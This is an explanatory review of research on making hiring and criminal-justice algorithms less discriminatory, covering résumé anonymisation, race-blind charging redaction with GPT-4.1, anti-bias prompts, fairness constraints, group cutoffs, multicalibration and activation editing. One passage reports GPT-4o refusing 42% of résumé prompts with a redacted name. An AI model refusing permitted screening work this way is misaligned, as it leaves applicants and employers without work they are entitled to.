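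In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021), Parasurama and Sedoc measured how much text they had to delete from résumés to hide gender. They took 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US IT firms and matched men with women who had similar experience, education and skills, so that a model could not just guess gender from occupation. The table shows how well models could still tell men from women, as an AUC (0.5 is no better than chance).

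| Text removed | Type of model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, emails and links | Word counts | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | Word counts | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same | Language model | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing words | Language model | 0.72 |
| Also the 40,000 most revealing words | Language model | 0.54 |

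After the first three deletions, words like "ballet" and "receptionist" still indicated women, and words like "forklift" and "scout" still indicated men. The language model, which can also use context and style, recovered most of the information about gender that the deletions had hidden from the simpler model.

Parasurama and Sedoc also trained a model to predict which applicants got a callback. Its performance began to fall only after the deletions had lowered the gender AUC to about 0.7. The real trade-off may be worse, because they did not retrain the gender model after each deletion, and a retrained model might have found other cues. It may also be better, because the callback model reproduced past recruiters' decisions, and some of the accuracy it lost may have come from reproducing their bias.

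### Anonymous résumés and human recruiters

A French law of 2006 required firms with more than 50 employees to use anonymous résumés, but the government never issued the regulations to enforce it. Instead, the state employment agency offered the service to volunteers in 2009 and let researchers test it, according to J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*. (J-PAL is a research network that runs randomised trials.)

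About 1,000 firms took part, 62% of those invited. For each vacancy, an agency employee first picked suitable applicants. The researchers then randomly assigned the firm to receive either ordinary résumés or ones without the name, address, gender, nationality, photograph, age and family details. J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)* gives results for 1,268 applicants. In this study, minority candidates were people who were born abroad, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighbourhood.

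Firms interviewed minority candidates 2.4 percentage points less often than other candidates when résumés were ordinary, and 13 points less often when they were anonymous. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points. The number of interviews and offers per vacancy stayed about the same, so anonymity changed which candidates got them.

Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, offer two explanations. First, when the firms that volunteered saw ordinary résumés, they were about twice as likely to interview minority candidates as the firms that had declined to take part, and anonymity stopped them from favouring these candidates. Second, minority applicants more often had interrupted work histories. Recruiters seem to have made allowances for such gaps when they knew an applicant's background, which they could not do when the résumés were anonymous.

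The French government dropped the policy in 2015, partly because of this trial. But the trial measured only the effect of anonymity at firms that chose it. A compulsory scheme would also cover the firms that declined, where minority candidates did worse to begin with, and might help those candidates.

*Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, an IZA World of Labor review, covers trials in six countries. In most of the trials, minority and majority candidates with comparable qualifications had similar callback rates once their applications were anonymous. The review treats France as the exception. Whether anonymity helps minority candidates depends on how recruiters treated them before. In Gothenburg, Sweden, it raised women's chances of a job offer but not migrants'. At a European research institution that was trying to recruit more women, it lowered women's callback rate. Across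 eight German organisations, the results varied with how each had treated candidates before.

An employer should therefore find out which groups its recruiters favor before it hides applicants' identities. Even where anonymity helps, it ends at the interview, where a recruiter can still discriminate.

### Removing names for a language model

The same reasoning applies to software. Most recent language models slightly favour women in matched-application tests, so hiding names from the models will usually remove a small advantage for women.

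In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues put 12 male and 12 female names on each of 60 Japanese résumés and had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, score them from 1 to 10. The same résumés scored 0.16 points higher on average with female names than with male names. When a filter replaced the name with a neutral placeholder, nearly all of this gap disappeared.

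That result was almost guaranteed, because the paired résumés were identical apart from the name. Real résumés differ in other ways, and Tan and colleagues showed that models can infer gender and ethnicity from hobbies and languages. GPT-4o also refused to answer 42% of the prompts with a hidden name, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter. If a recruitment system treated a refusal as a rejection, it would reject many applicants for no reason.

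### Race-blind charging

The largest effort to hide race in criminal justice concerns prosecutors. California now requires them to make an initial charging decision from a police narrative without names, explicit mentions of race or ethnicity, or descriptions of skin colour. Any effect on sentences is indirect, because the charge determines which penalties a judge can consider, but the judge still sees the defendant.

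Half of California's 58 county prosecutors' offices use a free program called bc2 for the redaction. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, who developed it, describe these steps:

1. Software converts the police report, which may be a poor scan, into text.
2. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, picks out the narrative, the part where officers describe what happened.
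3. GPT-4.1 replaces the revealing details with labels. One person always gets the same label, such as "Victim 3", so the prosecutor can follow the story.
4. The program compares the new text with the original. If more than about 10% of the characters have changed beyond the expected labels, it rejects the result and tries again.

The program removes more than the law requires, including addresses, neighbourhoods, businesses, hairstyles, and hair and eye colour. It keeps quotations in African American English because the exact words may matter to the case, although dialect can be a cue to race.

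To check for leaks, Walia and colleagues collected 4,879 police reports from 42 states and tested 1,067 of the longer narratives. A newer model, GPT-5.5, searched each redacted narrative for anything bc2 had missed. A person also checked 103 reports, which let the researchers correct for GPT-5.5's mistakes. They counted a narrative as a failure if it contained a single leak, even in thousands of words.

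By this standard, 3.3% of the narratives still contained something the law requires prosecutors' offices to hide, compared with 98.2% before redaction. The failure rate was 6.7% with locations included. An earlier version of bc2 had failed on 30%, partly because it missed police abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman. The researchers found these errors in the same reports they used for the final test, so the program may do somewhat worse on new reports.

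Police narratives are much harder to redact than résumés. Hoffstedde and colleagues used OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which caught every name in the résumés but missed at least one name in 67% of the police narratives.

Prosecutors used bc2 to review at least 119,030 cases in 2025. Their offices reported incomplete redaction in 0.7% of the reports bc2 processed, but this is probably too low because the calculation appears to include more than 93,000 cases from Los Angeles County, which gave no figures for failed reviews. Without Los Angeles, the reported rate is about 1.6%. More often, the prosecutor already knew about the case or had seen identifying information, which stopped about 3,700 of the 71,000 reviews outside Los Angeles.

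A perfectly redacted narrative can still reveal race, so Walia and colleagues also tested the redaction policy itself. They had a language model rate clues such as names, places, clothing and cars in 1,445 narratives. They used these ratings to predict whether the person arrested was white, then repeated the prediction without the clues each kind of redaction would remove. They scored the predictions with AUCs that compare people arrested in the same county.

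| Clues available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything in the narrative | 0.821 |
| What remains after the redactions California requires | 0.702 |
| What remains after bc2's redactions | 0.627 |
| Only basic facts, such as the county and alleged offence | 0.529 |

Even full compliance with the law would leave the prediction well above the last row, which is about the lowest redaction could achieve. The additional redactions in bc2 remove 43% of the remaining difference (0.702 − 0.627, divided by 0.702 − 0.529). Walia and colleagues therefore suggest that California require prosecutors to hide locations and more physical descriptions. It is more certain that these redactions help than that they remove exactly 43%, because the calculation assumes flawless redaction and an experienced local prosecutor might notice different clues than a language model does.

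None of this shows whether race-blind charging makes charges fairer. Walia and colleagues have finished a randomised trial on that question, but their September 2026 paper does not report the results. Earlier studies have found differing amounts of racial bias in charging decisions, and if there is little, redaction can't remove much. Prosecutors who can't see race might also assume that everyone belongs to the group they see most often. And as in the French trial, hiding identity would end any leniency towards minority defendants along with any harshness.

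### Telling a model not to discriminate

Adding a sentence to a prompt takes even less work than redaction, and an early test was encouraging. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether to offer someone a job, a loan or parole. For each decision, the prompts described a person in a paragraph and varied only the person's age, race and gender. Without any added instruction, the model favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60.

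The researchers then added various instructions. In two of the most effective, they told the model that the law forbade it to consider protected traits, or asked it to decide as if it had seen a version of the case without them. These cut the average gap to about 0.15 in log odds, roughly the difference between a 50% and a 54% chance of a yes. The new answers correlated with the original ones at about 0.92, so the model was still distinguishing between cases.

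Later tests were less favourable. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, adapted 65 of the same scenarios for GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. They also gave each model versions of the scenarios that left out race and gender, which showed what it would decide without knowing them.

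Instructions reduced the gaps between groups but did not close them, and both models still favoured Black people. The instructions also moved the models' answers further from those they gave when identity was hidden. The table shows the average distance between the two sets of answers, in log odds.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
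| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Read a redacted copy as well, and use only that | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Many of these shifts would not change a decision, because a model that is already almost certain to say yes would only become more certain. But some instructions made the models more likely to say yes in general. A correlation can't show this, since it stays the same if every answer moves by the same amount. So Tamkin and colleagues' high correlation does not rule out a similar shift in Claude 2.0.

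An instruction can also reverse a gap. In a scholarship case, GPT-4.1 at first favoured men by 0.67 in log odds, but it favoured women by 1.95 when Christian and Mazor asked it to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's race and gender. This is probably because a model can't remove information from its input, so it has to estimate how far the information has moved its answer, and may correct too little or too much.

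Hiding the information avoids this problem. Christian and Mazor let each model send a redacted question to a fresh copy of itself. When the researchers supplied the copy's answer to a properly redacted question, the models mostly adopted it, and the gaps between groups were no longer statistically significant. Without this help, the models queried a copy in at most 35% of cases and often left "he" or "she" in the question. An employer with a standard application form would do better to redact the text before giving it to the model.

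### Where instructions work

Hoffstedde and colleagues also tried instructing the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender and judge only skills, experience and achievements. They found no meaningful reduction in the overall gap. In GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, the advantage for women shrank somewhat but remained statistically significant. In Llama 3.3 70B, it grew slightly.

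Tamkin and colleagues used paragraph-long profiles, many of which stated race and gender outright, and warned that longer documents might give different results. Hoffstedde and colleagues instead used whole résumés in which only the name signalled gender. When Karvonen and Marks added company details to the prompt, they found large gaps under all four of their anti-bias instructions.

The input can't be the whole explanation, however, because Christian and Mazor used short, explicit scenarios from the same collection and still found gaps. The model probably matters too, and Tamkin and colleagues tested only one. No experiment has varied the model, the length of the document and the type of cue separately, so it isn't clear which matters most. An instruction's success with one model on short profiles is therefore weak evidence that it will work for an employer who uses another model on real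 résumés.

The wording of an instruction may also be ambiguous. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested a statement telling models to uphold the company's values of "diversity, equity, and inclusion" by judging everyone fairly. A model could interpret this as a request for equal treatment or as a hint to favour women. The experiments were done for a thesis completed in 2024 and used 120 résumés and older models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Without the statement, the models were about 14% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, but most offered women less pay. The statement did not consistently reduce either gap.

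Their measure of success is weak, though, because it is based on p-values. These depend on the number of answers as well as the size of the gap, so they can't show how much any instruction helped.

### Asking for reasons

Gerszberg and colleagues also asked the models to explain their answers, but this was no more reliable than the fairness statement. The models hired 15% to 26% fewer candidates when they had to give reasons, and 34% to 40% fewer when the prompt also contained the fairness statement. A recruiter who asked for explanations to make decisions more transparent could therefore reject many more people of both sexes.

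The request did not reliably narrow the gaps between groups in the newer models that Tan and colleagues tested, and it also made the scores more sensitive to irrelevant details. The average share of jobs for which a group reached the top score fell from about 30% to 24%.

The effect of asking a model to reason may depend on what it is asked to reason about. Tamkin and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 to think about how to avoid bias before deciding, and this did reduce discrimination. Gerszberg and Tan and their colleagues asked only for the reasons behind a decision, which a model can give without considering bias.

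## Changing the model, the score or the cutoff

If hiding identity and instructing the model don't reduce discrimination enough, engineers can reweight the data before training, add a fairness constraint during training, or adjust the scores or cutoffs afterwards.

Reweighting makes some past decisions count for more than others. Suppose a firm's records cover 600 men, of whom it hired 300, and 400 women, of whom it hired 100. The overall hiring rate was 40%, so if sex had made no difference, the firm would have hired 240 men and 160 women. The engineer gives each hired man a weight of 0.8, each hired woman 1.6, each rejected man 1.2 and each rejected woman 0.8. In the weighted data the firm hired 40% of each sex, so a model trained on them is less likely to learn to favour men. Reweighting only makes sense if the original difference was unfair, because if the men who applied really were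 better qualified, the model would learn something false from the weighted data.

A fairness constraint changes what training rewards. Training normally looks for the model with the fewest errors, and the engineer adds a penalty for the gap between groups:

total = error rate + λ × gap

One model might have an error rate of 20% and a gap of 8 points, and another an error rate of 21% and a gap of 2 points. If λ is 0.1, the totals (error rate plus λ times the gap) are 20.8 and 21.2, so training selects the first model. If λ is 0.5, they are 24 and 22, so it selects the second. Whoever chooses λ is deciding how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

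Free software toolkits include methods of both kinds, but *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) notes that they work mainly on whole groups. A model can treat groups equally on average and still treat applicants unequally in particular jobs. Both kinds of method also require the race or sex of the people in the training data, which employers often don't have or won't share.

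### A separate cutoff for each group

Adjusting the cutoff is the simplest change, and the one where it is easiest to see who ends up worse off. In this invented example, a court has accurate risk scores for two groups of 800 defendants.

| Risk of reoffending | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 640 |
| 40% | 200 | 80 |
| 70% | 200 | 80 |

If the court detains everyone with a risk of 40% or more, the false positive rate is 33% in group A (180 of the 540 people who would not reoffend) and 11% in group B (72 of 648). Raising group A's cutoff to 70% lowers its rate to 11%. This releases the 200 people in group A with a 40% risk. Of these, 120 will not reoffend, but 80 will, which harms their victims. The 80 people in group B with the same 40% risk stay in jail, and they can object that they are detained because of their group.

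The trade-off is worse if the court has to keep the number of detainees at 560. The least harmful way to equalise the false positive rates is then to release 89 group A defendants with a 40% risk of reoffending and jail 89 group B defendants with a 10% risk, chosen by lot. Both rates become 23%. About 80 of the newly jailed people would not have reoffended, and the number of released people who reoffend rises from 104 to about 131.

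Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved that when risk scores are accurate, the rule that prevents the most crime while equalising false positive rates is always a set of group cutoffs like these. They then estimated the drawbacks of such rules for 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, the source of the COMPAS data. They built their own formula to predict violent reoffending within two years, without using race, and every rule they tested detained 30% of defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend violently, a single cutoff detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The table compares three fairer rules with the single cutoff.

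| What the rule equalises between races | Detainees whom a single cutoff would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| False positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of earlier convictions | 10% | 4% |

Closing an 18-point gap in false positive rates would mean about 7% more violent crime by released defendants. The percentages are more useful for comparing rules than for forecasting crime, because pretrial detention rarely lasts two years.

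The main objection is that the estimate relies on arrests to show who reoffended. Suppose that, in the invented example, police miss half of the reoffending by group B's "10%" defendants, so their real risk is 20%. Jailing 89 of them then prevents more crime, and the swap leads to 18 extra reoffenders instead of 27. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that the problem is smaller for violent crime, where the racial mix of people arrested roughly matches what victims report. That seems right for violent crime, so the estimate is more trustworthy there than it would be for drug offences.

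They also list changes that need no separate cutoffs. A court could collect better data, raise the cutoff for everyone, or send risky defendants to supervision instead of jail, so that a mistake does less harm.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

US disparate impact law already gives a reason to look for a less discriminatory model. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) explain in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a plaintiff first shows a disparity, and the firm can answer that its practice serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to an alternative that serves the need equally well with less disparity.

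Such alternatives often exist because many models are about equally accurate. Training involves chance, such as which records the computer samples, and two models with the same error rate can make their mistakes on different people. A firm can therefore train 100 models, discard the inaccurate ones, and keep the one with the smallest gap between groups.

In theory, the gap between two groups' selection rates can often be closed without making a model less useful. Suppose a hiring model's usefulness is the share of suitable applicants it selects minus the share of unsuitable ones it selects, and two groups of 500 applicants contain 250 and 200 suitable people. A perfect model would select only those people and score 1. Adding 50 of the 550 unsuitable people, all from the second group, would equalise the selection rates and lower the score to 0.91. So for any model that scores below 0.91, there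 is an equally useful rule with no gap. Real tools score far lower. COMPAS, for example, scores about 0.3 on ProPublica's figures. But it may be impossible to find such a rule without knowing the outcomes in advance.

In practice the gains are smaller. Laufer and colleagues trained thousands of models on two standard data sets, repeatedly drew 100 of them, kept the one with the smallest gap, and checked it on new data. On census records, used to predict who earns more than $50,000, this cut the gap by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model. Usefulness rose slightly with one type and fell with another. On a small German credit data set, where the gap was already tiny, they found no significant reduction. Neither data set concerns hiring decisions or sentencing.

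The search also regularly fails to pick the model with the smallest gap on new data. Even on the census records, it picked that model only 30% to 73% of the time. It would therefore be unfair to punish a firm merely because it rejected a model that later turned out to be less discriminatory.

A plaintiff with hindsight can cheat in the other direction by proposing a "model" that memorises the right answers for the firm's old data and accepts all of its recent applicants. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and show no disparity among the recent applicants, but no employer could use it. Laufer and colleagues conclude that no formula can define a less discriminatory algorithm, and that courts will need a standard of reasonableness.

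Firms worry that the search could go on forever. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping when the expected benefit of one more model falls below the cost of training it. If another model costs $500 and the firm values a one-point cut in the gap at $50,000 (both figures are invented), it would stop once it expects to gain less than 0.01 points. On credit and housing data, the gains fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than ten. Training that many models is cheap for simple formulas, so cost is a weak excuse for not searching at all, but retraining a large language model 60 times would be far more expensive.

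*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that the law should require developers and users of such models to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory ones. US policy is moving the other way. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices that discriminate unintentionally. Firms have less reason to search if they don't expect anyone to ask whether they did. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Burrows calls traditional civil rights law one of the few existing tools for holding automated hiring systems to account.

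### Pymetrics

The hiring company Pymetrics built a search like this into its product. Applicants play short online games that measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. For each job, 50 to 100 of the client's best employees play the same games, and Pymetrics trains a model to tell them apart from other players. It then tests the model on more than 10,000 past players whose race and sex it knows, and looks for the combination of game features that predicts best with the least bias. Every model must have an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for race and for sex. If none passes, the company goes back to the client to reconsider who counts as a top employee, or abandons the model.

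Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, checked whether Pymetrics' software did this. They read the source code and confirmed that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They also fed the software manipulated employee data and could not get a biased model past the test. A careless data scientist could skip the test, but each model's builder had to complete a checklist of over 100 questions, which a second data scientist reviewed along with the code. They concluded that Pymetrics had passed the audit.

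The auditors agreed in advance not to question the 0.8 threshold or examine combined groups such as Black women, and they did not check whether the games predict job performance. Pymetrics paid for the audit, although it paid the university before seeing the results, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 4.2 million real applications that Pymetrics scored for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, even after a correction for the number of positions tested. Those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.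 Such gaps were more common in computing and mathematical jobs (17% of positions) than in sales (3%).

The two studies are compatible because Pymetrics tested its models on a balanced sample of past players, who may differ from the people who apply for a particular job. A model that passes with a ratio of 0.82 could fail if the applicants differ even slightly from that sample. Pymetrics said it also retested models on real applicants and replaced those that failed, but a gap can affect thousands of people before that happens. Race was unknown for 60% of applicants, so the exact figures are uncertain. We also don't know how large the gaps would have been without the search, which may have prevented many of them.

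### Multicalibration

Correcting a score separately for race and for sex can leave errors for combinations of the two. Suppose 250 Black women, 250 Black men, 250 white women and 250 white men all have a score of 30%. If 20% of the Black women and 20% of the white men reoffend, along with 40% of the Black men and 40% of the white women, the rate is 30% for each race and each sex. The score looks calibrated when race and sex are checked separately, but it is off by 10 percentage points for each of the four groups.

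Multicalibration corrects such errors. The designer lists the groups to protect, including overlapping ones, and sets a tolerance, such as 3 points. A program checks every combination of group and score. If the observed rate for a combination differs from the score by more than the tolerance, the program changes those people's scores to the observed rate. It repeats this until every combination is within the tolerance.

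Each correction makes the score more accurate. If the people corrected are a share q of the population and their scores were off by δ, the mean squared error falls by q × δ². Correcting the Black women in the example lowers it by 0.25 × 0.1², or 0.0025. The error can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. Unlike equalizing false positive rates, multicalibration therefore usually doesn't reduce accuracy. It would suit a score like PATTERN, whose general version overpredicts reoffending by Black women relative to white women.

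Multicalibration can't help very small groups, because errors in their scores are hard to distinguish from chance. With 250 people, chance moves an observed rate of 30% by about 3 points, so a 10-point error stands out. With 30 people, chance moves it by about 8 points. Multicalibration also fits the score to recorded arrests, so it reproduces any bias in policing more closely. Even a perfectly multicalibrated score will have unequal false positive rates when base rates differ, as the impossibility results imply.

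### Editing a model's activations

None of these methods transfers easily to an employer that uses a ready-made language model and has no training data. Concept editing is designed for this case. While a model reads a résumé, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Karvonen and Marks changed these numbers so that race and sex could no longer affect the answer. Their method works as follows:

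1. **Average by group.** They gave the model short profiles that signal race or sex, taken from the collection by Tamkin and colleagues, and averaged the activations at each layer for each group.
2. **Take the difference.** Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives a direction that stands for the trait. They also rescaled it, so that numbers that always vary a lot did not dominate.
3. **Find the midpoint.** They measured how far each group's average lies along that direction and took the point halfway between.
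4. **Shift every activation.** When the model reads a real résumé, the program moves each activation along the direction to the midpoint, at every word and every layer.

If v is an activation, u is the direction (with length 1) and b is the midpoint, the edited activation is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u measures how far v lies along u. An example with two numbers instead of thousands, and without the rescaling, shows the effect. Let the average be (6, 2) for white profiles and (2, 5) for Black ones. The difference is (4, −3), so u is (0.8, −0.6). The two averages lie at 3.6 and −1.4 along u, which makes b 1.1. Now suppose a résumé produces (5, 3) under a white name and (1, 6) under a Black one. After the edit, both become (4.12, 3.66), and the model can no longer treat them differently.

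The match is less exact in a real model, but the edit still worked well. Karvonen and Marks tested it on the four open models that had developed racial gaps of up to about 12 points in favour of Black candidates when the prompt included company details. After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when a college was the only sign of race, which is strong evidence that the direction captures something general about race rather than a list of names. Still, a gap of 2.5 points is not negligible, since it would be slightly larger than the average racial gap at large US employers.

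Editing the models lowered their scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. A cruder edit, which moved activations to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. In simple prompts with little bias to remove, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. These results don't show whether an edited model still recognises the better of two candidates, which an employer would most want to know.

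### Why an earlier attempt worked less well

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had more trouble with two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They invented university and job applicants who differed only in name. They then trained a program to find the part of each model's activations that represents race, rather than subtracting averages. In up to 85% of cases, swapping that part between two applicants changed Gemma's decision the same way swapping their names would have.

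They then replaced that part with its average across all races. This cut Gemma's bias, measured by how much its decisions vary with the applicant's name, by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. The admissions result was partly an overcorrection. Gemma had admitted 62% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, and afterwards it admitted 58% of white applicants and 63% of Black applicants. The method failed for Llama in hiring. Deleting the race information from Gemma altogether made it reject every job applicant, so it was useless for hiring despite a perfect bias score.

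The edit also transferred poorly. One built for admissions worked for hiring, but when Nguyen and Tan presented the same applicants' details as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the acceptance rate fell from 41% to 4%. An employer could break the tool without noticing by changing its application form.

Several differences might explain why Karvonen and Marks did better. Their models were much larger, and they edited a single direction per trait at every layer, while Nguyen and Tan edited 500 dimensions of Gemma's activations at one layer. Nobody seems to have directly replicated either study, so it is unclear which of these differences mattered.

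An edit can change what a model outputs while the information stays inside, where another part of the model might use it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested standard ways of steering Llama 2 7B's output from one gender to the other, in a task that did not involve hiring. A newly trained classifier could still identify the original gender in 89% to 99% of cases after steering, compared with 78% before any edit. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) shows that shifting a model's internal representation of a candidate's expertise changes its hiring decisions, and that tests of behaviour often understate the distinctions a model makes internally. If a model associates expertise with men, removing the direction for sex might not remove all of that association.

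Neither Karvonen and Marks nor Nguyen and Tan edited out disability or age. The omission matters because *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* found a penalty for disabled candidates. As Hoffstedde and colleagues point out, this kind of editing also requires access to the model's weights, so employers that use GPT, Claude or Gemini depend on the developer to do it.

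### Using race or sex to correct a score

Many of these remedies use protected traits to reduce discrimination, which US law limits. Since 1991, it has barred employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to race-norming, a practice in which state employment offices in the 1980s ranked job seekers on a federal aptitude test only against members of their own racial group. A Black and a white applicant with the same percentile could therefore have quite different raw scores. Group-specific cutoffs for a hiring test would break the 1991 rule, and multicalibration probably would too if it adjusted an applicant's test score by race.

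A search for a less discriminatory model is safer, because the employer applies one model and one cutoff to everyone. But in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven committed disparate treatment by discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored well enough. The court also said that, before anyone takes a test, employers may consider how to make it fair to all races. Comparing models before scoring real applicants is therefore safer than switching models after seeing who passed.

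The 1991 ban doesn't cover courts, but they must still follow the Constitution. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect race-specific cutoffs for defendants to trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that US judges apply, because a Black defendant could go free while an equally risky white one stayed in jail. Many people also object to this on moral grounds. Defenders of separate cutoffs reply that "equally risky" means equally likely to be arrested, and that a single cutoff holds people to the same standard only if police do too.

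Sex is treated differently. US courts apply a less demanding test to it, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS to consider it, and PATTERN has separate versions for men and women. There is a strong accuracy argument for this, because a score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk, as COMPAS did in Broward County. But a sex-specific score can also mean a longer sentence for a man than for a woman with the same record. The law professor Sonja Starr objects that a sentence should not depend on the average behaviour of a group a person was born into.

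The accuracy argument is weaker for race. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues added race to their formula, its predictions did not improve. They mention another reason to include it, which is that a factor such as stable housing may predict reoffending less well for minorities than for white people, and a formula that leaves out race can't adjust for this.

The economist Will Dobbie and the law professor Crystal Yang defend a narrower use of race in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020). They would include race when building a score, so that other facts don't act as proxies for it, and then ignore it when scoring people. Suppose each earlier conviction really adds 4 points to the chance of rearrest, and belonging to group A adds 10. Members of group A also have more convictions on average. If the designers leave race out, the formula attributes part of the 10 points to convictions and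 might give each one 6 points instead of 4. If they include race, the formula gives each conviction the correct 4 points. They then assign everyone the same value for race, halfway between the groups, so that two people with the same record get the same score.

Dobbie and Yang tested this idea on pretrial data from New York City and found that it would substantially reduce the number of Black defendants detained compared with commonly used formulas. They argue that it serves equal protection better than leaving race out, since a formula that excludes race can still penalise people for it. A court might disagree because the designers use race. No US court seems to have ruled on a score built this way.

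Their method also gives up calibration. In the example, the corrected score is 5 points too low for group A and 5 points too high for group B, measured against arrests. If the 10-point difference comes from heavier policing, the correction brings the score closer to people's real behavior. If it reflects a real difference in offending, the corrected score understates the risk in group A. A court can't tell which is true from arrest records alone.
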